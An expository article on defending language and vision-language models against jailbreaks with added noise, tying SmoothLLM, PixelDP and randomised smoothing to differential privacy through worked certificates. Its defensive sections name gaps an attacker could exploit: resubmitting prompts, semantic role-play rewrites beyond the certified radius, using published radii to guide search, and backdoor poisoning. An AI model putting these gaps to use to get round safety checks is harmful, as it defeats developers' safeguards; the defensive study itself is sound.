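# Differential privacy and noise-based defences against jailbreaks

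## Jailbreaks, added noise and differential privacy

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. Some defences against jailbreaks add random noise to the input, usually several times, then run the model on each altered copy and combine the results. Some of these defences carry mathematical guarantees based largely on differential privacy, a theory that computer scientists developed in the 2000s for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any individual. Differential privacy limits how much a small change to an input can shift the output of a randomised procedure. This limit protects a patient whose record is added to a medical database, and it also helps prevent an attacker from overturning a model's refusal by adding a string to the prompt.

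### Jailbreaks and the inputs they use

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Automated search produces many of them. A program tries strings until one, placed after a harmful request, gets the model to comply, and that string often looks like gibberish. Other jailbreaks are fluent prose, such as a role-play, a hypothetical, or a goal split over several innocent-looking messages. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of six jailbreak defences, call the fluent kind semantic jailbreaks and the searched-for kind token-level. Noise affects the two kinds differently, because a machine-optimised string tends to stop working when a few of its characters change, while a fluent prompt keeps its meaning despite a few typos.

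Skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Models differ widely, though. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much a reliable jailbreak costs. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

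How a defender can use noise depends on the form in which the input reaches the model. Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A vision-language model also accepts images, which are grids of pixels, each with a number for its red, green and blue intensity. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of these numbers, and changing one from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves the picture looking the same. Token numbers only identify entries in the vocabulary, so there are no values between them, and token 5,001 is not a slight variation on token 5,000. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise, the bell-curve kind that defenders routinely add to pixels, has no clear meaning for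 tokens. Defences for text therefore swap characters, mask words, or add noise to the lists of numbers that the model computes from the tokens.

### Ten copies and a vote

SmoothLLM, a widely studied defence for text, shows the idea in its simplest form. Suppose an attacker sends a harmful request followed by a string that reliably overcomes the model's safety training. The defender makes ten copies of the whole prompt, changes a random tenth of the characters in each, and gets the model's response to each copy. If seven responses refuse and three comply, the user gets a refusal because the majority refused.

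How often does the vote come out right? Let α be the probability that one randomly altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The alterations are independent, so the number of failures among N copies follows the binomial distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds, counting a tie as a success for the defender:

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

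With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. A single altered copy would let the attack through one time in five. The vote reduces the per-attempt breach probability, the chance that one attempt gets a harmful answer past the defence, to 0.6%. With α = 0.6, the defence holds 83% of the time. With α = 0.3, it holds only 15% of the time, which is worse than a single altered copy would do, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the copies already have.

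Everything then depends on α, which varies with an attack the defender does not choose. SmoothLLM's guarantee derives α by assuming that an attack string always fails once some number k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) objects that this rarely holds in practice, since success rates fall gradually as more characters change. Differential privacy offers a way to derive α from a limit on how far the attacker's input is from one that the model handles safely, without a theory of how attacks fail.

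### Differential privacy, by way of a count

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) illustrates the privacy problem with a medical database. Someone who knows that a certain Mr X is in the database asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern large groups and look harmless, but subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

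Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which they first presented in 2006, proposed to answer such questions with noise, and gave an exact standard for how much protection the noise provides. Their term for the randomised procedure that takes in a database and gives out an answer is a mechanism. Two databases are neighbouring if they differ by an agreed small change, here the presence of one person's record. In the form that is now most common, a mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring databases x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

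Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The inequality does not depend on the adversary's prior knowledge or computing power.

For example, a hospital's database holds records of 1,000 patients, 130 of whom carry the trait, including Mr X. An adversary knows that exactly 129 of the other patients carry it, so an exact count would reveal that Mr X does too. To prevent this, the hospital first calculates the sensitivity of the count, which is the most it can change between neighbouring databases. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The hospital then adds noise to the count from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with density (1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ) at y. The scale λ is the sensitivity divided by ε, so ε = 0.5 gives λ = 2.

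Suppose the noise is +1 and the hospital publishes 131. If the true count is 130, the density at 131 is ¼ · e^(−1/2), or about 0.152. If it is 129, the density is ¼ · e^(−1), or about 0.092. The first density is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the second. An adversary who started at even odds should now put the chance that Mr X carries the trait at 62%. No published number could move that figure above 62% or below 38%, because the distances from any published number to 130 and to 129 differ by at most 1, so the two exponents differ by at most 1/λ, which is ε. Summing over all the outputs in a set S turns this bound on densities into the inequality above, with δ = 0.

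The published count is still useful. With ε = 0.5, it is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. This would also hold for a database of a million patients, because the noise depends on the sensitivity, not the number of records. A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise. At ε = 0.1, the two densities differ by a factor of at most 1.11, but the 95% margin grows to 30.

The δ is an allowance for rare failures. For example, a mechanism might publish each record in full with probability 1 in 1,000. No finite ε alone allows this, because a person's record can appear in the output only if it is in the database. With δ = 0.001, the mechanism satisfies the definition however small ε is, even though it exposes one person per run on average in a database of 1,000 people. Dwork and colleagues discuss a mechanism of this sort and find its "lottery" philosophy unpalatable. The usual remedy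 is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. A small δ is still often useful. Gaussian noise requires one, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit far out in the tails.

Much of what follows relies on the post-processing rule, which is that anything computed from a private output alone is equally private. The hospital can round its noisy count or publish only whether it exceeds 100, and the adversary can run any analysis on it, but the same ε and δ apply. For a fixed calculation g, g(M(x)) lands in a given set exactly when M(x) lands in some corresponding set, and the inequality already covers every set. If g is random, the same argument applies to each way its random choices could fall.

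NIST, the US standards agency, notes in presenting its guidelines for judging claims of differential privacy that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use it.

### From databases to prompts

The x in the definition can be an image or a prompt as well as a database of people. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats a single image as x and its pixels as the records. The paper aims to protect image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture slightly. For instance, a small sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car recognise it as a yield sign. The paper's system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early stage of the network's computation, so that no small change to the pixels can shift the distribution of the outputs by more than ε and δ allow.

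| Data privacy | Jailbreak defence |
|---|---|
| Database | Prompt or image |
| Record | Token, character or pixel |
| Neighbouring databases, one record apart | Prompts a few tokens apart, or images within a set distance of each other |
| Query, such as a count | The model's computation up to the point where noise enters |
| Later calculations on the noisy answer | The rest of the model's computation |
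| Released statistic | The model's decision, such as whether to refuse |
| An output that hardly depends on any one person | A decision that hardly depends on a few tokens or pixels |

Much of the method's appeal comes from post-processing, the property described in the row on later calculations. A modern network is too complicated for anyone to work out how sensitive its final output is to each pixel, and post-processing makes this unnecessary. The defender bounds the sensitivity of the first step and adds noise there. The guarantee then carries through all the remaining layers, provided that no connection bypasses the noise.

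Suppose, for example, that a model with added noise complies with a plainly worded harmful request in 2% of runs, and that the noise gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001 for changes of up to some number of tokens. Then no change of that size can raise the rate of compliance above 1.65 × 2% + 0.1%, or about 3.4%. If the system takes a vote over ten independent runs, the chance that a majority comply is below one in a million. Lecuyer and colleagues prove the stronger result that, when the margin is wide enough, no change within the given distance can alter the averaged decision.

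PixelDP applies differential privacy when a model is used, making its output insensitive to the pixels of a single input. This is easy to confuse with the more familiar use of differential privacy, in which developers treat the training set as the database and train a model not to reveal it. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that neither kind of privacy guarantees the other.

### Who supplies the data

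The correspondence between privacy and jailbreaks is incomplete because the adversary controls different things in each, and this difference determines which privacy results a defender can use. In privacy, the data stay fixed and the adversary chooses the questions, whereas in a jailbreak the adversary supplies the data and the question of whether to answer or refuse stays fixed. Dwork and colleagues define privacy for a "static data set" and an adversary who sends queries, and Dwork and Roth observe that the vast majority of the literature works with a single static database.

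Differential privacy results about one run of a mechanism on one pair of neighbouring inputs apply unchanged to noise-based jailbreak defences. They include the inequality itself, the rules for scaling noise to sensitivity, and post-processing. They hold even if the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random draw, because the inequality covers every neighbouring input, including the worst one.

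An adversary who sees ten separately noised counts of the same patients can average away much of the noise, so differential privacy's composition rules add up the privacy loss from every release. The ten-copy vote averages out noise in the same way, but on purpose. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that their averaged output is not private and does not need to be. The attacker wrote the prompt, so there is nothing in it to hide, and the decision only has to be stable.

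The analogy is most likely to mislead when an attacker makes repeated attempts. A hospital can set a total for ε in advance and stop answering once queries have used it up, and its privacy guarantee to patients then holds. That guarantee makes sense because every query uses the same records. A jailbreaker's second attempt may be an entirely new prompt, with its own neighbours and its own chance of getting through, and a privacy budget applied to the first attempt doesn't limit that chance. Sending the same prompt again can also help the attacker. Lecuyer and colleagues name resubmission as one of only two ways for an attacker to improve the odds of getting past PixelDP's check. The other is to gain control of its random numbers.

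The guarantee also covers only prompts within a set distance of one that the model refuses, and an attacker who writes the whole input can go beyond that distance. A semantic jailbreak that recasts the request as a scene from a novel may share almost no tokens with the plain version, so a bound for changes of a few tokens does not apply to it.

Differential privacy over many queries is still the right tool in at least one setting where the adversary supplies the data. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys methods for summarising streams of data too large to store. Many of these methods make random choices at the start and rely on them throughout. Someone who watches the outputs can gradually learn about those choices and then feed in data that defeat the method. Researchers have used differential privacy to hide the random choices,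 which take the place of the patients' records. A jailbreak defence has the same kind of secret to protect if it draws its noise once and reuses it, but not if it draws fresh noise for every attempt.

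## From a privacy guarantee to a certified decision

Differential privacy limits how much a probability can change, but a defender needs to know whether a decision can change. Suppose a vision-language model refuses a harmful request on most noisy copies of the accompanying image, and the majority response decides the outcome. An attacker who alters the image may lower the share of refusals, and a large enough alteration could make compliance the majority. The certified radius is the distance within which a proof rules this out. Researchers first derived it from the (ε, δ) inequality, then derived a tighter bound from a statistical argument that did not use differential privacy, and later showed that a newer form of differential privacy gives the same bound.

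All three derivations can use the same example. The attacker alters only the image in a request, not the text. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to every pixel value and classifies each of the model's answers as "refuse" or "comply". The model refuses on 90% of noisy copies of the original image and complies on 10%. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values.

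### Why an average cannot move far

Lecuyer and colleagues begin with a lemma about averages. Let A be a randomised procedure whose output always lies between 0 and b. If A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then for any neighbouring inputs x and x′,

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + bδ,

where E stands for the expected value over the noise. The proof is short. The mean of a quantity between 0 and b equals the integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to b, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. The outputs above t form a set, so the privacy inequality applies at every threshold, and each probability at x is at most e^ε times the one at x′, plus δ. Integrating δ over an interval of length b gives bδ.

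A classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, so b = 1. Write A_k for the score of label k, and suppose k has the highest expected score at x. An attacker can lower this score and also raise a rival's. By the lemma, the expected score of k at x′ is at least (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε, while that of a rival i is at most e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ. Label k still wins if its lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound. Multiplying through by e^ε gives the PixelDP condition:

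E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ,

with the maximum taken over all labels other than k. The ε counts twice because the attacker may gain a factor of e^ε on each side of the comparison.

The δ is less of a concern here than in privacy, where it can be a small chance of exposing someone's record completely. A score cannot exceed 1, so a failure with probability δ shifts the average by at most δ. The condition already allows for that shift, so if it holds, the averaged decision cannot change. The defender can therefore use values of δ that would be too risky for protecting a database.

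### PixelDP in practice

To apply the condition, a defender has to decide how much noise to add to the image or to an early step of the network's computation. For Gaussian noise, Lecuyer and colleagues use the classical formula from the privacy literature,

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · L / ε, for ε up to 1,

where L is the size of change to guard against and Δ is the sensitivity of whatever comes before the noise. With noise on the pixels themselves, Δ = 1. With noise after a first linear layer, Δ is the most that the layer can stretch a change in its input. Training complicates this second choice. A network can learn to scale up its early outputs until the noise hardly matters, which voids the guarantee, so PixelDP holds the sensitivity of the early layers fixed throughout training.

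In the running example, the noise is on the pixels and the scores are the 90% and 10% shares. The defender may pick any ε up to 1, and the best choice turns out to be about 0.94:

- The factor e^(2ε) is 6.55, so the condition becomes 0.9 > 0.655 + 3.56δ.
- This allows δ up to 0.0687.
- Solving the noise formula for L gives 0.5 × 0.94 / √(2 ln(1.25/0.0687)), which is 0.47/2.41, or about 0.195.

No alteration of the image smaller than 0.195 can switch the decision to compliance. This is a modest distance, equivalent to changing a single pixel value by about a fifth of its range or a hundred values by 0.0195 each.

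The calculation takes the expected scores as known, but nobody can compute them exactly for a large network. PixelDP estimates them by the Monte Carlo method. It runs the network repeatedly with fresh noise, averages the scores and puts a confidence interval around each average. The condition must then hold even if the winner's score is at the lower end of its interval and the rivals' scores are at the upper ends of theirs. This leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, but the defender can make that chance as small as they like by using more runs. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 runs to certify a prediction, which took 42 times as long as a single run. For a prediction without a certificate, 25 runs were enough and took three times as long.

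PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on networks of practical size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, noise designed for changes of up to 0.1 lowered the accuracy of Google's Inception-v3 network from 77.5% to 68.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, noise designed for the same size of change lowered another network's accuracy from 95.5% to 87.0%. The noise let the ImageNet network classify 59% of test images correctly with a proof that no change smaller than 0.09 could alter the answer. Stronger noise, designed for changes of up to 1.0, reduced accuracy to 37.7% on ImageNet and 44.3% on CIFAR-10.

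The defended network also withstood attacks much larger than its proofs covered. Against an attack of size 0.5, the undefended Inception network fell to 11% accuracy, while the version with noise designed for 0.1 stayed above 60%. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better one may succeed, but the gap between the proven 0.09 and the tested 0.5 suggested, correctly, that the proof was too cautious.

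### A test between two bell curves

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) studied a smoothed classifier that returns the label the underlying network gives most often to noisy copies of the input. They found the largest radius around the input within which anyone can prove, from the vote shares alone, that this label won't change. They renamed the technique randomised smoothing because their analysis no longer used differential privacy.

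Let r be the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. Noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x, and noisy copies of x′ follow the same distribution centred on x′. The model refuses all images in one region of the image space and complies with all others. The defender knows only that the refusal region contains 90% of the first distribution, and needs to find the smallest share of the second distribution that it could contain.

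The worst possible network covers 90% of the first distribution and as little as possible of the second. It does this by taking points in order, starting where the first density is highest relative to the second, until it reaches 90%. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the best test between two statistical hypotheses. *UniCR* (2022) gives the version needed for smoothing. Let S be the set of points where the second density is at most some multiple t of the first. Any region that holds at least as much of the first distribution as S does must also hold at least as much of the second.

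For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far a point lies along the line from x to x′. The set S is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that line. The problem reduces to two Gaussians on a single axis, however many pixels the image has.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For the refusal region to hold a share p of the first curve, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre by r towards the boundary leaves a share of

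Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

on the refusal side. This exceeds one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.2816, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.2816, or about 0.64. The formula also gives the refusal rate on the way there: at least 75% at a distance of 0.3, and at least 61% at 0.5.

With more than two labels, the defender also has to bound how far the runner-up can rise. Let p₊ be a lower bound on the winner's share and p₋ an upper bound on the runner-up's. In the worst case, the runner-up occupies the far side of another flat boundary, and its share grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₋) + r/σ). Setting this equal to the winner's worst share and solving for r gives

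R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋)).

With two labels, p₋ = 1 − p₊ and this reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p₊).

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any change longer than R, some network has the observed vote shares but changes its decision. The network in use may withstand much larger changes than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct a network whose decision never changes at any distance, although its certified radius is close to zero. Proving a larger radius would take more information about the network than its vote shares. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) likewise notes that the Neyman–Pearson certificate is the tightest available to someone who knows only the probability of the prediction under the noise.

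In practice, the vote shares again have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of those 100,000 copies yield refusals, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If the defender can run only 100 copies and 90 yield refusals, the lower bound drops to 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. The number of copies limits the radius however robust the network is. Even if every copy yields the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies.

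On ImageNet, their smoothed network classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, taking 110 seconds of computation per image. Its accuracy without an attack was 67%. With more noise, 12% of images had a certified radius of at least 3, but accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. The network had to be trained on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images will not necessarily recognise noisy ones.

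### The same radius from differential privacy

By 2019 the theory seemed to have moved beyond its origin in privacy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) reconnected it to privacy through f-differential privacy, which Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su proposed in 2019. This definition replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a curve.

Imagine an observer who sees one output of a mechanism and must guess whether the input was x or x′. The observer can raise a false alarm, by guessing x′ when the input was x, or miss, by guessing x when it was x′. Avoiding one kind of error makes the other more common. A mechanism is f-differentially private if, for all neighbouring inputs, no guessing rule with a false-alarm rate of at most a has a miss rate below f(a). For Gaussian noise on inputs a distance r apart, the exact curve is

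G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ), with μ = r/σ.

This is Gaussian differential privacy: the observer's task is as hard as telling N(0,1) from N(μ,1).

Lyu and colleagues treat the model's decision as a guess about which image it received. In the example, the observer guesses the altered image, x′, whenever the model complies. The model complies on the original image 10% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 0.1. A miss occurs when the model refuses on the altered image, so the miss rate is the refusal rate on that image. It cannot be lower than G_μ(0.1) = Φ(1.2816 − r/0.5). This is the same expression as in the Neyman–Pearson argument, and it gives the same radius of 0.64.

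For several labels, a second guessing rule bounds the runner-up. The observer guesses x′ whenever the runner-up appears, which has a false-alarm rate of at most p₋, so the runner-up's share on x′ is at most 1 − f(p₋). The winner keeps at least f(1 − p₊). The decision therefore holds whenever

f(1 − p₊) ≥ 1 − f(p₋),

apart from an exact tie at the boundary. Putting in the Gaussian curve gives Cohen and colleagues' formula for R.

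Because of the post-processing rule, the argument doesn't depend on the network's internal workings. It holds for any noise with a known curve, including random edits to text, not just Gaussian noise. Lyu and colleagues wanted the connection mainly for privacy's composition rules, which let them certify defences that process an input in several noisy steps, each adapting to the results of the last.

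### Where the original bound lost ground

PixelDP's argument gave 0.195, although differential privacy can give 0.64. Most of the loss comes from the classical noise formula, which is simple but requires more noise than necessary. At a distance of 0.195 with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.94, the formula gives a δ of 0.069, while the smallest valid δ for this noise is about 0.0016, some forty times smaller.

Using exact values of δ in PixelDP's condition raises the radius to 0.52. The best ε is then zero, where the exact δ is 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1. The condition becomes 0.9 > 0.1 + 2δ, so δ must be below 0.4 and r must be below 2 × 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.524.

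The rest of the loss comes from the condition itself, which bounds the fall in refusals and the rise in compliance separately, with one pair (ε, δ) for both. With only two outcomes, bounding compliance is enough, since refusal remains the majority outcome as long as compliance stays below one half. The compliance rate on the altered image is at most e^ε × 0.1 + δ. At a distance of 0.64, this bound is lowest when ε = 0.82, for which the exact δ is 0.273. The bound is then 0.227 + 0.273 = 0.5, so this argument certifies every distance up to 0.64.

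| Argument | Certified radius (σ = 0.5, p₊ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| PixelDP's condition with the classical noise formula | 0.195 |
| PixelDP's condition with the exact δ | 0.52 |
| Exact δ, with the best ε for each outcome | 0.64 |
| Neyman–Pearson test, or f-differential privacy | 0.64 |

The defender runs the same procedure, with the same model and noise, in every row, but the proven distance more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom.

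The third row holds in general. A single pair (ε, δ) corresponds to straight lines on or below the curve f, and the full list of pairs, with the smallest valid δ for every ε, contains the same information as the curve. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calls this list the dual view and uses it to extend certificates to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants altered examples in the training data and later alters the input. The method treats training and answering as two randomised steps, combines their lists numerically, and certifies the final decision against both kinds of tampering. Its experiments cover small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Certifying noisy training this way takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to train many models to estimate the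 vote shares.

### What a certificate means

A certificate of radius R at an input x guarantees that the smoothed decision is the same everywhere within R of x, but not that the decision is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present certified defences, gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one particular label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, this useless classifier gets a certified radius of 0.34 at every input.

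The same applies to inputs that an attacker has already altered. In research papers, the certificate is usually computed for a clean test image with a known correct label. A deployed system receives only what the user sends, and Cullen and colleagues stress that a successful attack can itself be certified. If a jailbreak image lies well inside the region where the model complies, the defender's certificate will be for compliance. That certificate shows only that the smoothed model refuses no image within the radius R. If the attacker started from an image that the smoothed model refuses, that image must be more than R away from the jailbreak image.

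The useful certificate for a jailbreak defence is therefore one for refusal, computed in advance on a plain harmful request. It covers every altered version within the radius, including those nobody has tried. Lecuyer and colleagues propose two ways to use certificates. A developer can compute them on a test set to find what share of cases stays correct under any attack of a given size. A deployed system can also act only on certified decisions and pass the rest to a person. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of PixelDP's predictions had a certified radius above 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct. Cullen and colleagues are more sceptical of the second use. They argue that only a missing certificate is a reliable signal for action, and that a defender should not show certificates to users because an attacker can use the radii to decide where to search.

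A certificate also assumes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, while a real defence uses only a few. This difference matters a great deal near the edge of the certified radius. In the running example, an alteration of size 0.6 is inside the radius of 0.64, but the refusal rate there could be as low as 53%. A vote over ten copies, with ties counted as refusals, would let the attack through up to 30% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note a related weakness in their own prediction procedure, which abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker can make it abstain often without leaving the certified radius.

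They suggest certifying a margin instead of a bare majority, using the same formula. To keep the refusal rate at 80% or more, the alteration must stay below σ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.8)), which is 0.22. Within that distance, the ten-copy vote has at most a 0.6% chance of being breached on each attempt. The margin reduces the certified radius by about two-thirds, but it limits the breach probability of the actual vote, while a bare majority certifies only the ideal vote.

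## How much noise to add, and what counts as a small change

A certified radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ, so a defender can cover larger attacks by adding more noise, as long as the model still recognises the input. The amount needed depends on which changes the defender counts as small. A little noise is enough to hide one swapped token or one altered pixel, but hiding a suffix of twenty tokens, or a faint change to every pixel, can take so much that the input is barely recognisable.

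### Noise in proportion to sensitivity

All the rules for scaling noise depend on the sensitivity Δ. The Laplace scale Δ/ε, which the hospital used for a single count, also works for a list of numbers if each number gets independent noise and Δ is the largest possible sum of their absolute changes. The density ratio for the whole list is the product of the ratios for the individual numbers, so the exponents add up to at most ε.

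The density of Gaussian noise depends on straight-line distance, so its Δ is the square root of the sum of squared changes. This can be much smaller than the sum of absolute changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes each of them by 8/255, or about 0.031, the absolute changes add up to 4,722, but the straight-line distance is only 12.2. Gaussian noise therefore suits changes that are spread over many pixels.

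PixelDP used the classical Gaussian formula, in which σ is proportional to 1/ε. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that it breaks down at both ends. As ε approaches zero, the formula calls for unlimited noise, although σ = Δ/(2δ) is already enough for ε = 0. It also can't be stretched to large ε. At ε = 50 and δ = 0.01 it would give a σ of 0.06Δ, while the true requirement is at least 0.1Δ. Their replacement, the analytic Gaussian mechanism, uses an exact condition. Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

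Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

The first term is the probability that input x produces an output at least e^ε times as likely under x as under x′. The second is e^ε times the probability that x′ produces one of those same outputs. The difference is the smallest valid δ, which the earlier comparison of radii used. The condition has no closed-form solution for σ, but a computer can find σ by trial and error in moments. With Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, σ is 4.6, while the classical formula gives 7.6.

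Gaussian differential privacy needs only one parameter, μ = Δ/σ. This is because, as Balle and Wang recall, the logarithm of the density ratio under Gaussian noise is itself Gaussian, with mean μ²/2 and variance μ².

| Rule | Noise | What Δ measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Scale Δ/ε | Sum of absolute changes | Any ε above 0, with δ = 0 |
| Classical Gaussian | σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε | Straight-line distance | ε below 1 |
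| Analytic Gaussian | Smallest σ that meets the exact condition | Straight-line distance | Any ε |
| Gaussian differential privacy | σ = Δ/μ | Straight-line distance | Any μ above 0 |

### Where the noise can go

Every rule in the table requires a limit on how far a small change to the input can move the numbers that receive the noise. Without one, a tiny change could move those numbers by more than the noise can mask. PixelDP ensured such a limit by adding noise either to the pixels themselves or after a first layer with fixed sensitivity. The limit is harder to ensure for language models.

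The earliest place to add Gaussian noise in a language model is the embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for each token. Swapping a token replaces one list with another, and because the vocabulary is finite, the distance between two lists has a maximum. If the defender rescales every embedding to length 1, a swap moves the input by at most 2, and d swaps at different positions move it by at most 2√d. Insertions are harder to handle, because a token added near the start shifts every later token by one place and changes the numbers at all those positions.

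In later layers, the activations at each position depend on tokens at other positions, so swapping one token can change the activations at many positions. A defender can still limit the change by scaling any activation vector with a norm above C down to norm C, since two vectors with norms of at most C are never more than 2C apart. But this limit applies to every pair of inputs, including a recipe request and a bomb request, so noise strong enough to hide a difference of 2C makes all prompts hard to tell apart. The guarantee is useful only if small changes to the input shift the activations much less than a change of subject does.

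### From one token to twenty

Suppose the noise gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 for neighbouring prompts, which differ in one token. A chain of 20 single-token changes leads to a prompt that differs in 20 tokens. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.5, so all 20 together multiply it by at most e^10, or about 22,000. In general, a guarantee of ε for one change becomes dε for d changes. Privacy researchers call this group privacy, because the same calculation limits what a database can reveal about a family of d people.

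This makes guarantees for single tokens weaken quickly as more tokens change. If a model complies with a harmful request in 2% of noisy runs, the bound on compliance is 3.3% after one changed token, 40% after six and 66% after seven. Past six changed tokens, the proof no longer guarantees that most runs refuse. At 20, the bound is far above 100%, so it rules nothing out. A nonzero δ also grows, to δ(e^(dε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 34,000 times its original value for 20 tokens. To keep the total for 20 tokens at ε = 0.5, the defender would need ε = 0.025 per token, which requires twenty times as much Laplace noise.

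The chain argument assumes the worst case, in which every step pushes the output the same way. With Gaussian noise on embeddings, the defender can guarantee a majority of refusals against more swaps than that argument allows. Suppose one swap gives μ = 0.5 and the model initially complies 2% of the time. Refusals then remain the majority as long as the total μ stays below 2.05. Adding up the steps gives a total of 0.5d for d swaps, which allows four swaps. But swaps at different positions change different numbers in the embeddings, so the straight-line distance grows only with √d. The true total is therefore 0.5√d, which allows 16 swaps.

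### A faint change to every pixel

Images have the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers commonly test image classifiers by letting the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On the 224 by 224 picture, such a change can have a straight-line length of up to 12.2. If the model refuses on 99% of noisy copies, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.99), or 2.33σ, so covering 12.2 takes a σ of about 5.2.

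Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the noise on a typical pixel would be five times the range from black to white. Averaging over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels would reduce the noise to about 0.16, but would leave only a 7 by 7 image.

By the same arithmetic, a tolerable amount of noise covers only very small changes. With σ = 0.5 and 99% refusals, the radius is 1.16. Spread evenly over the picture, that is 0.003 per value, or about three-quarters of one brightness step. An image file cannot store a change smaller than one step, so the certificate does not cover even a one-step change to every value.

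*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that noise of a different shape mostly can't do better, as long as it is drawn independently for each pixel value from one symmetric, continuous distribution. The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all d values. An attacker who raises each value by a small amount c raises the sum by cd, while the independent noise terms partly cancel and spread the sum by only σ√d. The attacker therefore gains a factor of √d, whatever the shape of the noise. In the example, the bound requires σ to be at least 1.7 for any noise of this kind, which is still well beyond the range from black to white. Uniform noise is much worse and would have to extend about 2,400 in each direction.

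*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence and allows any noise distribution. Suppose the noise must protect every possible network whenever the leading label is ahead by more than some margin δ. The paper shows that no permitted attack may then change the probability of any set of noisy images by more than δ. This condition is exactly (0, δ)-differential privacy, so privacy is necessary for a guarantee that holds for every network, as well as being one way to obtain it. It follows that, for at least 99% of pixel values, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to the number of pixel values. The constant in the bound is small, so the bound establishes how the noise must grow with image size, but not how much noise an image of a given size needs.

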